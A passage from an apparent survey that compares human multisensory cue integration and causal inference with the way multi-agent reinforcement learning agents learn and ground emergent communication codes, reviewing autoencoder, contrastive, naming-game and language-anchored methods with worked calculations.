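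Suppose a person looks at a stick while holding it. Vision gives a length of 10 cm with a standard deviation of 1 cm, and touch gives 12 cm with a standard deviation of 2 cm. The reliabilities (1 ÷ variance) are 1 and 0.25, so the weights are 0.8 and 0.2. The combined estimate is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 12 = 10.4 cm, with a standard deviation of √(1 ÷ 1.25) ≈ 0.89 cm.

Ernst and Bülthoff describe an experiment, published in 2002, in which Ernst and a colleague tested whether people do this. Four people judged the height of a raised bar, about 55 mm on average, by looking at it, gripping it between finger and thumb, or doing both. The bar was virtual. Two force-feedback devices simulated its feel, and a screen viewed through stereo glasses showed its image, so the experimenters could add noise to the image and make the seen and felt heights differ by up to 6 mm. None of the participants noticed these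 conflicts.

The experimenters first measured each sense alone. By touch, people could reliably detect a difference of about 8.5% of the bar's height. By sight, they could detect 4% when the image was clear but only 20% when it was noisiest. These thresholds are proportional to the standard deviations, so the formula predicts that vision should have a weight of

0.085² ÷ (0.04² + 0.085²) ≈ 0.82

with the clear image and about 0.15 with the noisiest one. When people used both senses, their judgements moved from the seen height towards the felt height much as predicted.

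They also detected smaller differences with both senses than with either alone, again close to the prediction. This result is needed to establish integration because, as Ernst and Bülthoff point out, people who used one sense at a time and switched between them according to reliability would show the same average weights but gain no precision.

Helbig and Ernst (2007), in *Optimal integration of shape information from vision and touch*, found the same pattern with real objects. They suggest that people integrate the two signals more readily when they know that both come from one object.

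### A message in place of touch

Suppose a partner holds the stick and sends its length as a number. The receiver sees the stick and has learned that the partner's numbers give lengths in centimetres with a standard deviation of 2. If the receiver's visual estimate is 10 cm and the message is 12, its combined estimate is 10.4 cm with a standard deviation of 0.89. The message works as touch did, because it adds independent information about the same length.

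Further training changes the partner's code so that its numbers give the stick's temperature instead of its length. The receiver again sees 10 and receives 12. It still calculates a length of 10.4 with a standard deviation of 0.89, so it is more confident than it would be from sight alone, even though the message no longer has any bearing on length.

The receiver's actual errors are larger. If the stick is 10 cm long and the partner's numbers now average 15 with a standard deviation of 5, the combined estimate is 1 cm too long on average. Its typical (root-mean-square) error is

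√(1² + 0.8² × 1² + 0.2² × 5²) ≈ 1.6 cm,

compared with 1 cm for a receiver that ignores the message.

The receiver cannot detect this from the combined standard deviation, which depends only on the standard deviations it assumes and not on how far apart the two estimates are. If the partner sent 50, the receiver would estimate 18 cm and still calculate a standard deviation of 0.89.

The formula also requires both estimates to be on the same scale, and even estimates made within one body may need converting first. Ernst and Bülthoff give the example of someone knocking on wood, who can see, hear and feel where the knock occurs. The eyes and ears locate it relative to the head, so the nervous system has to use signals from the neck muscles to convert these positions into body coordinates before averaging them with the felt position of the hand.

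Decoding is the equivalent step for a message. A receiver that gets the symbol K instead of 12 must convert K into a length before it can average it. Neck muscles supply the information needed for the equivalent conversion in a person, but a receiver has no such signal for its partner's code, so it must have learned the code already.

### One cause or two?

People don't always merge what they see and hear. *Distilling noise characteristics and prior expectations in multisensory causal inference* (2026) uses the example of a hunter who sees a branch move and hears a chirp. The hunter can locate a hidden bird better by using both cues than by using either alone, but if the wind moved the branch, using its movement makes the estimate worse. The hunter must therefore judge whether the sight and the sound have the same cause.

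Körding, Beierholm and colleagues (2007), in *Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception*, built a model of this judgement. Let x_V be the position at which a person senses a flash and x_A the position at which they sense a sound. Either both have one cause (C = 1) or each has its own (C = 2). Before the flash and the sound, the person gives a common cause the probability p_common. Afterwards, Bayes' rule gives

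P(C = 1 | x_V, x_A) = p(x_V, x_A | C = 1) p_common ÷ [p(x_V, x_A | C = 1) p_common + p(x_V, x_A | C = 2) (1 − p_common)].

The model then calculates two estimates of the sound's position. One combines sight and hearing, weighting each by its reliability, and the other leaves out sight. The final estimate is an average of the two, with the first weighted by the probability that the sight and sound have one cause and the second by the probability that they have two.

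Körding and colleagues tested the model on 19 people. In each trial, participants saw a brief flash, heard a burst of noise, or both, at any of five positions from 10° left to 10° right of centre. They pressed buttons to report where each had come from. The model explained 97% of the variance in their responses with four fitted parameters, whereas a model that always merges the two signals explained 56%. In data from another experiment, where people said whether they perceived one cause or two, the first model explained 72% of the variance in their answers.

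The fitted prior probability of a common cause was only 0.28 on average. The fitted standard deviations were 2.1° for vision, 9.2° for hearing, and 12.3° for where people expected things to be. From these values we can work out how the probability of a common cause changes when the flash seems to be straight ahead:

| Sensed position of the sound | Probability of a common cause |
|---|---|
| 0° | 39% |
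| 10° | 31% |
| 20° | 14% |
| 30° | 3% |

A review from 2026, *Coupling Causal Inference and Cross-Modal Recalibration*, reports the same gradual change from merging to separation across behavioural studies.

A receiver with this ability would be better protected against a changed code. If it saw a stick of about 10 cm and its partner sent 50, it could infer that the number probably didn't refer to the stick's length and give it little weight. It would still accept a message of 12, because 12 is close to what it sees.

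This protection depends on overlap between the two inputs. Suppose the eyes gave no information about position, so that σ_V grew without limit. Then p(x_V, x_A | C = 1) and p(x_V, x_A | C = 2) would become equal and cancel out of the formula. The probability of a common cause would stay at 0.28 wherever the sound seemed to come from.

A receiver is in the same position when a message describes something it can't observe. If the stick is behind a wall, the receiver can't check the partner's number against its own estimate. General knowledge about sticks may help it reject a length of 500 cm, but not a wrong length of 12 cm. It has to rely on how much it already trusted the partner.

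A message that repeats what the receiver can already observe is the easiest to check but adds the least information. Messages in Traffic Junction were at the opposite extreme because the cars could not see each other at all.

Other evidence can partly make up for missing overlap. Körding and colleagues note that outside the laboratory, the prior probability of a common cause depends on timing, experience and context. According to a 2017 review, *Assessing the Role of the 'Unity Assumption' on Multisensory Integration*, this prior is stable over time for a given person and task. A stable prior suits sights and sounds, whose relationship rarely changes, but it suits messages only while the partner keeps the same code.

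### Links between senses that people learn

People seem to learn some of the links between their senses, as agents learn the links between messages and objects. This partly answers the objection that messages are arbitrary, whereas sight and touch are naturally linked because an object has the same shape whether a person sees it or feels it.

In 1688, the Irish lawyer William Molyneux asked whether a person born blind, who could tell a cube from a sphere by touch, would recognise them by sight if they became able to see. Researchers from Project Prakash, which finds and treats children with curable blindness in India, published a test of this in 2011. They studied five people aged 8 to 17 who had been blind from birth because of cataracts or clouded corneas. Within two days of surgery, the participants examined a large toy shape and then had to pick it out from a pair.

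They were right 98% of the time when they used touch throughout and 92% when they used sight throughout. When they had felt the first shape and had to find it by sight, they were right only 58% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers retested three of them with new shapes, between five days and nearly five months later. All three did clearly better than chance, without any training in between.

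*Obstacles to Testing Molyneux's Question Empirically* recounts another possible explanation for this result from Schwenkler, who argues that the participants may not yet have been able to form proper visual representations of the shapes. They could have matched one picture to another by simple features, such as the number of lines, but those features would not have helped them find a shape they had only felt.

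Some links between the senses also seem to need no learning. In *First-sight recognition of touched objects shows that chicks can solve Molyneux's problem*, Versace, Freeland and Emmerson (2024) hatched chicks in darkness and let them touch either smooth or bumpy objects for 24 hours. When the chicks first saw light, those that had touched smooth objects approached a smooth object more than those that had touched bumpy ones.

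More direct evidence of learning comes from a link that an experimenter invented. Ernst (2007), in *Learning to integrate arbitrary signals from vision and touch*, chose brightness and stiffness because he expected them to be unrelated in everyday life. Twelve people looked at small virtual squares and pressed them with a finger. During training, stiffer squares were always brighter for one group and always darker for the other. Each person completed 500 training trials in about an hour.

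Ernst tested for learning by checking whether integration made some objects harder to tell apart. Suppose a person has learned that brighter squares are stiffer. If they press a square that is slightly too bright for its stiffness, integration pulls their impressions of both properties towards values that fit the rule. Another square that breaks the rule by a different amount may end up giving the same impressions, so the two become hard to tell apart. Two squares that both fit the rule, one brighter and stiffer than the other, remain easy to distinguish.

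In each trial, people had to find the odd one out of three squares. Before training, nine of the 12 people detected differences that followed the rule and differences that broke it equally well. After training, these nine were on average worse at detecting differences that broke the rule than those that followed it. The other three had shown some asymmetry from the start, and theirs also changed in the predicted direction. In total, 11 of the 12 showed the expected effect. None of those who were unaware of the experiment's purpose reported noticing the rule.

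The study was small, and three participants knew its purpose. Ernst also expected people to lose the link during the final test, so he mixed in further training trials, which made up a third of the total. The experiment therefore shows that people can learn such a link quickly, but it doesn't show how long the link lasts.

These findings have mixed implications for messages. They support Wang and colleagues by showing that an arbitrary link need not prevent integration. Ernst's two groups learned opposite rules, much as separate pairs of agents can learn opposite codes.

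However, the participants learned their rule because they hundreds of times saw and felt the same square at the same moment. The newly sighted children could also look at things while holding them. Ernst calls the underlying difficulty a correspondence problem, and states that signals cannot be integrated unless the mapping between them is known. Having separate pathways for sight and touch did not supply that mapping. To learn a code in the same way, a receiver would need to get messages while observing the things they describe.

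### How a sender differs from a sensor

Light from a stick reaches the eye whether or not anyone wants to communicate, but a message reaches the receiver because of the sender's policy, and only the sender's code connects it to the stick. As long as that code is known and stays fixed, this difference doesn't change the calculation. A thermometer's scale is also a convention, and anyone who knows it can use a reading as evidence.

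Studies of people who make decisions together confirm that messages can work like sensory cues. *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* (2012) considers two cricket umpires who disagree about whether a bowler's foot crossed the line. It treats each umpire's perception as a normal distribution with its own mean and standard deviation, as in the example of the stick. *The role of metacognition in human social interactions* (2012) describes an experiment in which pairs of people judged which of two displays contained a patch with slightly different contrast. When they disagreed, they talked it over, and their joint decisions were better than those of the better partner alone.

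These people shared a language, but they still had to work out what their partner's expressions of confidence meant. *Interpersonal alignment of neural evidence accumulation to social exchange of confidence* (2023) notes that the same words or numbers can mean very different degrees of certainty for different people.

Such differences can change a decision. Suppose one person is 70% sure that the patch was in the first display, the partner is "fairly sure" that it was in the second, and the two judgements are independent. If the partner is right 65% of the time when "fairly sure", the odds in favour of the first display are (0.7 ÷ 0.3) × (0.35 ÷ 0.65) ≈ 1.26, and the pair should choose it. If the partner is right 80% of the time, the odds fall to about 0.58, and they should choose the second.

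In *Does interaction matter?* (2014), a simple rule based on confidence was as accurate as interaction when the two partners were about equally reliable, but less accurate when their reliability differed. Partners who could interact took into account how credible each other's confidence was.

#### Changes in the code

Human senses are not completely stable either, since bodies grow and eyesight changes. Kayser and Heuer (2025), in *Perceived Multisensory Common Cause Relations Shape the Ventriloquism Effect*, study one way people adjust. After people are exposed to sights and sounds from different places, the place where they hear a sound shifts. Researchers still disagree about whether this recalibration follows directly from integration or is a separate process.

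Changes in the senses usually preserve order. If new glasses make everything look 5% larger, a 10 cm stick looks like 10.5 cm, and longer sticks still look longer. The old interpretation remains roughly right, and vision and touch disagree in a regular way that can guide the correction. When a sender swaps two symbols, however, the old interpretation of each can be entirely wrong. Symbols such as A and B also have no natural distance between them, so a receiver can't treat a changed code as a slightly noisier version of the old one.

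A receiver may also face a completely new code when it gets a new partner, as in cross-play. People's senses almost never change so suddenly. The newly sighted children came closest to such a change, and at first they could not reliably match sight to touch.

#### Calibration through action

People can also test their senses by acting. A passenger who sees the train on the next track start to move may think their own train is moving. Ernst and Bülthoff point out that looking out of another window resolves the ambiguity. Someone unsure of a stick's length can turn it, bring it closer or run a finger along it. Each action changes what they see and feel in ways they can predict from experience.

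A receiver can systematically vary its own observations, but it usually can't vary the sender's messages in the same way. Receivers that can ask questions or move an object while the sender describes it are exceptions.

The receiver can also act on a message and observe the result. In the game of the two doors, it finds out whether the parcel was there, which is enough to learn a code of two symbols. But the receiver can calibrate its interpretation this way only while it is still learning. Experimenters commonly fix a network's weights after training, and then even a long run of failures will not change how the network interprets messages, unless it has learned to use a memory of past outcomes.

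#### What the sender leaves out

A sender can also choose what to report. Suppose a corridor is blocked half the time, and a scout sends a warning in 80% of the cases where it is blocked and never when it is clear. If no warning comes, the probability that the corridor is blocked falls to

0.5 × 0.2 ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1) = 1/6.

If the radio is broken, silence carries no information and the probability remains ½. The receiver has the same input in both cases, so the right conclusion depends on the information it has about the scout's policy and the state of the radio.

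People choose where to look, which also affects what they can conclude from seeing nothing. But they know where they have looked, whereas a receiver often doesn't know what its partner observed and decided not to mention. Selection also has an advantage, since a good sender can pick out the one fact the receiver needs, which light and sound cannot do.

### Heard speech

Speech seems to be the best case for the comparison, because people hear it and combine it with what they see. Tong, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Crossmodal associations modulate multisensory spatial integration*, give the example of a noisy room where listeners combine the sound of a voice with the movement of lips to identify which of several people is speaking. This usually makes the words easier to understand. Körding and colleagues give the example of a ventriloquist's audience, who hear the voice as coming from the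 puppet because its mouth moves in time with the speech.

Now suppose the listener doesn't know the speaker's language. The listener can still tell where the voice is coming from, match it to a face and perhaps notice that the speaker is angry. Sight and hearing give information about the same physical event, so cue combination works as usual. But the listener can't tell whether the speaker said that the bridge is closed or that lunch is ready. Watching the lips more closely may make the sounds clearer but won't explain what the words mean.

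Hearing speech and understanding it are different problems. Cue combination and causal inference explain how people locate a voice, make out its sounds and decide whose it is. To understand what the speaker is saying, people also need to know what the words refer to, which they have learned from other speakers.

Learned agents often only have to work out what a message means. In many experiments, messages arrive as exact symbols or vectors, so the receiver has no background noise to filter out and knows exactly what the sender transmitted. Perceiving the message better would therefore help little, because the receiver is in the same position as someone who clearly hears every syllable of an unknown language.

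Wang and colleagues could respond that a child also can't understand the sounds it hears at first and learns their meaning with the help of its other senses. Their citations on human experience include Deb Roy and Alex Pentland's *Learning words from sights and sounds* (2002), which presents a computational model of word learning. A child who repeatedly hears "ball" while looking at a ball receives, like Ernst's participants, two inputs that go together because of a single object. On this view, the comparison with the senses does apply to messages, but in how a receiver learns a code rather than in whether it has a separate encoder.

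## How can training tie messages to shared experience?

Agents that learn only from a shared reward have much weaker evidence about what a message means than a child who sees a ball while hearing the word "ball". The reward often comes many steps after the receiver acts on the message, and it reflects only how well the agents did overall. Several training methods therefore tie messages to something besides the reward: the sender's own observation, the messages other agents send at about the same time, a partner's perception of the same object, or a sentence in a human language.

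### Messages that compress an observation

An autoencoder consists of two networks. The encoder compresses an input into a short code, and the decoder tries to reconstruct the input from that code. Lin, Huh and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Ground Multi-Agent Communication with Autoencoders*, used the compressed code as a message. Each agent works as follows:

1. An image encoder turns the agent's view of the environment, o, into a list of 128 numbers, φ(o).
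2. A second encoder compresses this list into a few discrete symbols, which form the message. In one task the message had ten binary symbols, so there were 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible messages.
3. A decoder inside the same agent tries to recover the 128 numbers from the message. Training reduces the error

   L = ‖φ(o) − φ̂(o)‖²,

   where φ̂(o) is the reconstruction.
4. The agent broadcasts the message. Each receiver encodes the messages it gets, joins the result to its own image features and chooses an action. Reward trains this part in the usual way.

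The reconstruction error doesn't depend on the receiver, so messages begin to carry information even while other agents ignore them. This removes half of the joint exploration problem, since the receiver has something to learn from early in training. The positive signalling loss of Eccles and colleagues had a similar aim, but a sender could satisfy it by reporting almost anything consistently. Reconstruction requires the message to preserve as much information about the observation's features as it can hold.

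Lin and colleagues tested the method in three environments. In the CIFAR game, named after a collection of small photographs, two agents each see a photograph from one of ten categories. They exchange messages for five steps and then guess the category of each other's photograph. The other two were RedBlueDoors and FindGoal, the grid games in which Wang and colleagues later added their fusion module to this method. Lin and colleagues compared the method with three sets of baseline agents. The first had no communication channel. The second learned messages from reward, much as in RIAL but with separate weights. The third did the same but also used the signalling and listening losses. The table gives averages with 95% confidence intervals over ten training runs.

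| Method | CIFAR game, reward | RedBlueDoors, reward | FindGoal, steps needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No channel | 0.082 ± 0.009 | 0.123 ± 0.096 | 169.0 ± 26.8 |
| Messages learned from reward | 0.099 ± 0.013 | 0.174 ± 0.009 | 184.8 ± 25.2 |
| The same, with signalling and listening losses | 0.142 ± 0.019 | 0.729 ± 0.072 | 158.0 ± 12.3 |
| Autoencoder | 0.348 ± 0.041 | 0.984 ± 0.002 | 103.5 ± 20.2 |

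The CIFAR game is the only one of the three that agents can't solve without communication. Each correct guess earns 0.5, so random guessing earns 0.1 on average, and all three baselines stayed close to that. The autoencoder agents guessed right about 35% of the time, so their messages carried some information about the categories.

In RedBlueDoors, the agent that opened the blue door became much more decisive as soon as its partner had opened the red one. The doors were on opposite sides of a 10 × 10 grid and each agent saw only 3 × 3 cells, so the first agent usually couldn't have seen the red door open and must normally have learned of it from a message.

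Lin and colleagues also let reward shape the messages by training a message policy on top of the autoencoder. Results got worse in two environments and stayed about the same in FindGoal. They suspect that adding the message policy brought back the joint exploration problem.

Without any influence from reward, however, the sender has no way to select what matters. Suppose a message has one bit and the observation has two independent features: brightness, which is equally likely to be +3 or −3, and the presence of a key, which is equally likely to be +1 (present) or −1 (absent). If the message gives the brightness, the decoder's best guess for the key is 0, which leaves a squared error of 1. If it gives the key, the error is 9. The autoencoder will therefore send the brightness, even if only the key affects the reward. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their method may fail where agents need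 to be selective.

They also point out that agents "need not use the same symbols to mean the same things". Each agent trains its own autoencoder, and reconstruction doesn't favour one labelling over another, so two agents can send different symbols for the same red door. Receivers can still interpret the messages because their networks keep each sender's message in its own place in the input, so they can learn a separate code for every partner. The method ties each message to the sender's experience, but the receiver has to learn how the message relates to its own.

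### Messages as views of one state

In *Learning Multi-Agent Communication with Contrastive Learning* (2023), Lo, Foerster and colleagues tried to get the whole team to use a single code. At any moment, each agent observes part of the same state, so the agents' messages are partial views of that state. Contrastive learning trains a network to produce similar outputs for inputs that belong together and different outputs for inputs that don't. Here, messages belong together if agents sent them within a five-step window of the same episode.

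Let m be a message, H(m) the other messages that belong with it, and K(m) all other messages in the batch, including those from other episodes. The loss is

L = −Σₘ (1 ÷ |H(m)|) Σₕ log [exp(m·h ÷ η) ÷ Σₖ exp(m·k ÷ η)],

where h runs over H(m) and k over K(m). Training first scales every message to length 1, so m·h measures similarity, with 1 for identical messages. The constant η was 0.1, which makes small differences count. Suppose the batch contains one message from the same moment, with a similarity of 0.9 to m, and one from another episode, with a similarity of 0.5. The fraction is e⁹ ÷ (e⁹ + e⁵) ≈ 0.98 and the loss is about 0.02. If the similarities were the other way round, the loss would be about 4.

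This loss trains only the part of each agent that produces messages, and reward trains the rest. Each message is a vector of four numbers. Each agent computes the loss from the messages it sends and receives, so it doesn't need access to its partners' networks.

Lo and colleagues compared their contrastive method with the autoencoder, the positive listening loss, DIAL and agents without communication. Their method did best in Traffic Junction, FindGoal and Predator-Prey, a game in which four agents that can't see each other must surround two moving prey. The gain was largest in FindGoal, where they had reduced each agent's view to 3 × 3 cells, and smallest in Traffic Junction, where agents did well even without messages. In Predator-Prey, the contrastive agents caught both prey in 67% of test episodes, compared with 52% for the autoencoder and 48% for agents without communication. With 60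 episodes per method, the lead over the autoencoder is only nine episodes, which could be due to chance.

They then tested whether agents on a team send the same message in the same situation. They fed one agent's observations to all the others and measured the cosine similarity of the resulting messages, which is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction. The contrastive agents scored between 0.92 and 0.98 in the three games, the autoencoder agents between 0.80 and 0.89, and those trained with DIAL or the listening loss between 0.49 and 0.69.

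Because no number in a message could be negative, even random messages would have high cosine similarity. Two vectors of four numbers drawn at random between 0 and 1 average nearly 0.8. The autoencoder agents' scores are therefore only weak evidence of a common code, but the contrastive agents' scores are stronger evidence. Agents that always sent the same message would also score 1, but these agents' messages varied with the goal's location. From messages sent when the goal was in view, a small classifier could tell which of five regions of the map the goal was in 91% of the time for contrastive agents and 76% for the autoencoder, compared with 20% for guessing.

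The loss may favour the goal's position because that position stays fixed within an episode and differs between episodes. Anything with this property helps tell messages from different episodes apart, whether or not it matters for the task. The loss also pulls together messages from agents that see different things, which could remove a detail that only one of them has observed.

If every agent sends the same message on seeing the goal, a receiver can apply what it learns from one partner to the others. But the loss doesn't determine which code the team will share, because the similarities between messages stay the same if every agent reorders the four numbers of its messages in the same way. When Lo and colleagues combined contrastive agents from separate runs in FindGoal, the agents took an average of 469 steps out of a maximum of 512, and the other methods did no better. In Predator-Prey,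 when agents were paired with partners from other runs of the same method, contrastive agents did best, although they too did far worse than with their own team.

### A sign that both agents infer

In both of these methods, the receiver accepts every message without comparing it with its own view of the same object. In *Generative Emergent Communication*, Taniguchi, Ueda and colleagues (2025) describe an approach in which such comparisons can drive learning. They treat a sign as a latent variable, a quantity that nobody observes directly and agents must infer from what they observe. Language emerges as the agents jointly perform a single Bayesian inference, although each has access only to its own perceptions.

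Suppose two agents look at the same object. Let w be the sign for it, and let z_S and z_L be what the speaker and the listener perceive. Each agent has a model of how likely its own perception is under each sign. If the two perceptions are independent given the sign, someone who knew both would calculate

P(w | z_S, z_L) ∝ P(w) P(z_S | w) P(z_L | w).

Neither agent can do this alone. The Metropolis–Hastings naming game solves the problem with a standard statistical method for sampling from a distribution by proposing values and accepting or rejecting them:

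1. The speaker draws a sign w* from its own belief, P(w | z_S), and sends it.
2. The listener compares w* with the sign w that it currently uses for the object. It accepts w* with probability

   r = min(1, P(z_L | w*) ÷ P(z_L | w)).

3. If it rejects w*, it keeps w.
4. The agents adjust their models to fit the signs they now use, and swap roles.

The listener's rule contains nothing about the speaker's perception. In general, the method multiplies the ratio of the probabilities of w* and w in the target distribution by the ratio of the probabilities of proposing w and w*:

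[P(w*) P(z_S | w*) P(z_L | w*) ÷ (P(w) P(z_S | w) P(z_L | w))] × [P(w) P(z_S | w) ÷ (P(w*) P(z_S | w*))].

The terms for the speaker's perception and the signs' frequencies cancel out, leaving P(z_L | w*) ÷ P(z_L | w), which the listener can calculate from its own model.

For example, two robots look at the same fruit and have two equally common signs, A and B. The speaker's perception has a probability of 0.6 under A and 0.2 under B, so it proposes A with probability 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. The listener currently uses B. Its own perception has a probability of 0.1 under A and 0.4 under B, so it accepts A with probability 0.1 ÷ 0.4 = 0.25. If the listener had been using A and the speaker had proposed B, the ratio would have been 0.4 ÷ 0.1 = 4, and it would certainly have accepted.

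If the robots repeat this with the same fruit and unchanged models, the listener switches from B to A with probability 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875 in each round, and from A to B with probability 0.25 × 1 = 0.25. In the long run it uses A in 0.1875 ÷ 0.4375 = 3/7 of the rounds. Someone who had both perceptions would give A a probability of 0.06 ÷ (0.06 + 0.08), which is also 3/7. The robots have combined their evidence without any reward or showing each other what they see.

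Taniguchi and colleagues use a naming game in which both agents perceive the object and take turns as speaker. They contrast it with a common form of the signalling game, in which the receiver must reconstruct the sender's observation x from the message m. Training maximises E[log R(x | m)], where R(x | m) is the probability that the receiver gives to the true observation. Up to a constant, this objective is a lower bound on the mutual information between observations and messages. The signalling game resembles an autoencoder split between two agents with fixed roles, and is difficult to extend to a larger population.

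The game meets the definition of grounding in shared experience more directly than the other methods, because agents keep a sign only if it suits what both of them perceive. This depends on joint attention. If the speaker is looking at a cup and the listener at a plate, the listener will judge the cup's name by how well it suits the plate. The labels remain arbitrary, since swapping A and B in both models leaves every probability of acceptance unchanged. Because the game has no task, the agents may agree on names for differences that have no practical use.

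In mainly theoretical work, Taniguchi and colleagues extend the idea to human language. They propose that people's conversations have in effect built a "collective world model" out of many individual experiences, and that large language models learn a statistical approximation of it from text. They acknowledge conflicting evidence on how reliably language models represent the world. But if the hypothesis is even partly right, agents could use an existing link between words and experience instead of building their own.

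### Anchors in human language

An early attempt to tie messages to shared experience used human labels. *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language* (2016) combined a referential game with a second task in which the sender learned the conventional names of objects in photographs. The sender and receiver still learned to communicate perfectly, and many symbols now corresponded directly to labels that people could read.

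People can't label every situation in a long task. Li, Nourkhiz Mahjoub and colleagues (2024), in *Language Grounded Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Human-interpretable Communication*, therefore obtained examples from a large language model. Their method, LangGround, has these steps:

1. Agents built on a language model play the task through an interface that describes their observations in English. They choose actions and write messages to each other.
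2. The experimenters record the message that went with each pair of observation and action.
3. An embedding model turns each recorded message into a vector, with similar vectors for sentences of similar meaning.
4. Other agents then learn the task by reinforcement learning. Whenever one of them is in a recorded situation, training pulls its message vector c towards the recorded vector h by reducing 1 − cos(c, h). Reward shapes the messages at the same time.

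To translate a message into English, the experimenters look up the recorded sentence with the most similar vector.

The recorded sentences break the relabelling symmetry. If a sender and receiver swapped their vectors for "prey to the north" and "prey to the south", they would earn the same reward, but the loss would rise because the swapped vectors would no longer match the recorded ones. Separate training runs with the same recordings should therefore arrive at similar codes.

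Du, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Efficient and Interpretable Multi-Agent Communication*, combined all of these losses except the naming game in a method called GLC:

L = L(policy) + λ_A L(language) + λ_R L(reconstruction) + λ_C L(contrastive).

The weights λ set the balance between the training losses. An autoencoder compresses each message into symbols that take 32 bits, whereas LangGround's vectors take 8,192 bits. Another network turns these symbols into a vector, which the language loss compares with the recorded sentence. That network could undo any reordering of the symbols, so the symbols are still arbitrary. A new partner has to use the translation to benefit from the link to English.

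#### Unfamiliar teammates

Du and colleagues tested this with teams of two trained agents and one agent built on GPT-4 Turbo that had never trained with them. An embedding model turned the newcomer's sentences into vectors for the trained agents, and the newcomer received the closest recorded sentences in return. In two of the tasks, the team searched a grid for a stationary prey. In the third, agents with different wire cutters had to find bombs in five rooms and cut the wires in the right order. The table shows the average number of steps, where lower is better, with standard deviations.

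| Team | Search, limited vision | Search, no vision | Bomb disposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLC agents only | 3.56 ± 0.79 | 7.63 ± 3.12 | 18.21 ± 2.64 |
| Language-model agents only | 6.79 ± 5.12 | 11.47 ± 5.05 | 15.96 ± 3.28 |
| GLC and newcomer | 7.85 ± 5.03 | 14.23 ± 3.81 | 18.70 ± 7.26 |
| LangGround and newcomer | 8.51 ± 5.76 | 15.52 ± 4.79 | 23.20 ± 10.61 |
| Autoencoder and newcomer | 10.26 ± 6.37 | 17.67 ± 4.63 | 20.34 ± 9.13 |
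| No communication, and newcomer | 10.72 ± 5.84 | 20.21 ± 0.08 | 31.15 ± 9.73 |

GLC had the best mixed teams in all three tasks. But each result comes from 24 episodes, and if the standard deviations describe the spread across those episodes, GLC's lead over LangGround is less than two standard errors in every task.

The autoencoder teams' symbols had no link to English, yet in bomb disposal these teams needed 11 fewer steps than the teams without communication, probably because the two trained agents still understood each other. Beating a team without communication therefore doesn't prove that the newcomer understood anything. GLC's lead over the autoencoder is clear only in the search without vision, where it is 3.4 steps, or nearly three standard errors. Some of that lead may come from better cooperation between the two GLC agents. Testing teams with a single trained agent would avoid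 this problem.

The newcomer was also more familiar than the word suggests, because the recorded sentences came from a closely related GPT-4 model. A person might phrase things differently or mention other facts. *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Toquebiau, Jun and colleagues, 2025) also reports that agents generalised better to new partners when they were trained to produce and interpret natural-language descriptions of their observations.

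#### Situations without a recorded sentence

Recordings rarely cover every situation, so Du and colleagues tested whether the link to English extends to states without them. They varied the share of states with a recorded sentence and measured the similarity between the agents' messages and those of a language model. The average cosine similarity fell from 0.83 with full coverage to 0.71 with 75%, 0.43 with 50% and 0.25 with 25%. They conclude that the link generalises to states without recordings.

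A simple calculation casts doubt on this. GLC trained without any language loss, in a version of the same game, had a similarity of 0.06. Suppose states covered by the recordings always score 0.83 and all others score 0.06. The average would then be 0.64 with 75% coverage, 0.45 with 50% and 0.25 with 25%. If the published scores average over all states, only the score for 75% coverage suggests any generalisation. The messages may have matched the recordings only in states that had them.

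A high similarity can hide errors, because two sentences that differ only in "north" and "south" may have very similar embeddings, although the difference could decide the task. The recorded messages can also be wrong. Li and colleagues note that language models lack grounding in the task environment and tend to hallucinate. If the recorded messages misdescribe an observation, training will teach the agents to repeat the mistake.

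### How much each method settles

The table compares what each method uses as an anchor and what it leaves open.

| Method | What anchors a message | What the anchor trains | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoding | The sender's own observation | The sender's encoder and decoder | Each agent may use different symbols; the message may leave out what the task needs |
| Contrastive learning | Other messages from nearby steps of the same episode | The part of each agent that produces messages | Which code the team shares; details that only one agent observed may disappear |
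| Naming game | Two agents' perceptions of the same object | Each agent's model of what it perceives under each sign | Which sign goes with which kind of object; whether the signs help with a task |
| Language anchoring | Recorded sentences from similar situations | The sender's message vectors | Situations without a recording; errors in the recordings |

Of these anchors, only language comes from outside the team, so only it can make separate teams use the same code. It is also the anchor least directly linked to experience, because the model generated the sentences from a description of the scene, not from observations of it.

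### When agents have different senses

Most of these experiments used agents that perceive in the same way, which Lin and colleagues list as a limitation of their own work. In *Learning to Communicate Across Modalities*, Pitzer and Mihai studied a sender that hears and a receiver that sees. For example, the sender might hear a dog bark, and the receiver must then pick out the dog from several pictures. A simpler dataset gave each of six shapes its own artificial sound. Messages were strings of bits, and the receiver could reply for up to ten rounds before choosing. For comparison, they trained pairs in which both agents could hear. The table shows the best accuracy for each message length.

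| Bits per message | Sender hears, receiver sees | Both hear |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 36% |
| 5 | 70% | 87% |
| 10 | 81% | 82% |
| 30 | 83% | 83% |
| 50 | 85% | 87% |

One bit can only divide six classes into two groups, so a receiver relying on it can be right in at most two cases out of six, or 33%. Both kinds of pair came close to this limit. Three bits are enough in principle to distinguish all six classes, but the pairs with different senses needed ten bits to reach 81% accuracy.

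The clearest difference is at five bits, where the entropy of the choice was also about twice as high for the receiver given pictures. The other differences are too small to interpret. Pairs in which both agents were given sounds did better with five bits than with ten, so chance alone seems to shift these figures by several points.

The messages also reflected the pitch of the sound, even when the receiver could only see, but the receiver seems to have made little use of such details. Flipping bits that were nearly constant within a class greatly reduced accuracy, while flipping bits that varied within a class had little effect, particularly when the receiver saw pictures. Single bits also had no fixed meanings. Flipping the last bit of the message for a heart reduced accuracy to chance, even though that bit was normally off for the other classes too.

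These messages are only partly grounded in shared experience. Both agents perceive something that varies with the object's class, so the class can connect a sound to a picture. By contrast, the robot that received K observed nothing that varied with heat. Pitch has no counterpart in the receiver's pictures, so anything the message conveys about pitch is grounded only for the sender.

Pitzer and Mihai then took a sender that had been trained with a receiver of pictures and paired it with a receiver of sounds from another training run. Both agents now perceived sounds, but their accuracy was only 9.2%, compared with 82.5% for the sender and its original partner. Guessing among six classes would give about 17%. A receiver that doesn't know the sender's code can score below chance if it consistently mistakes one class for another.

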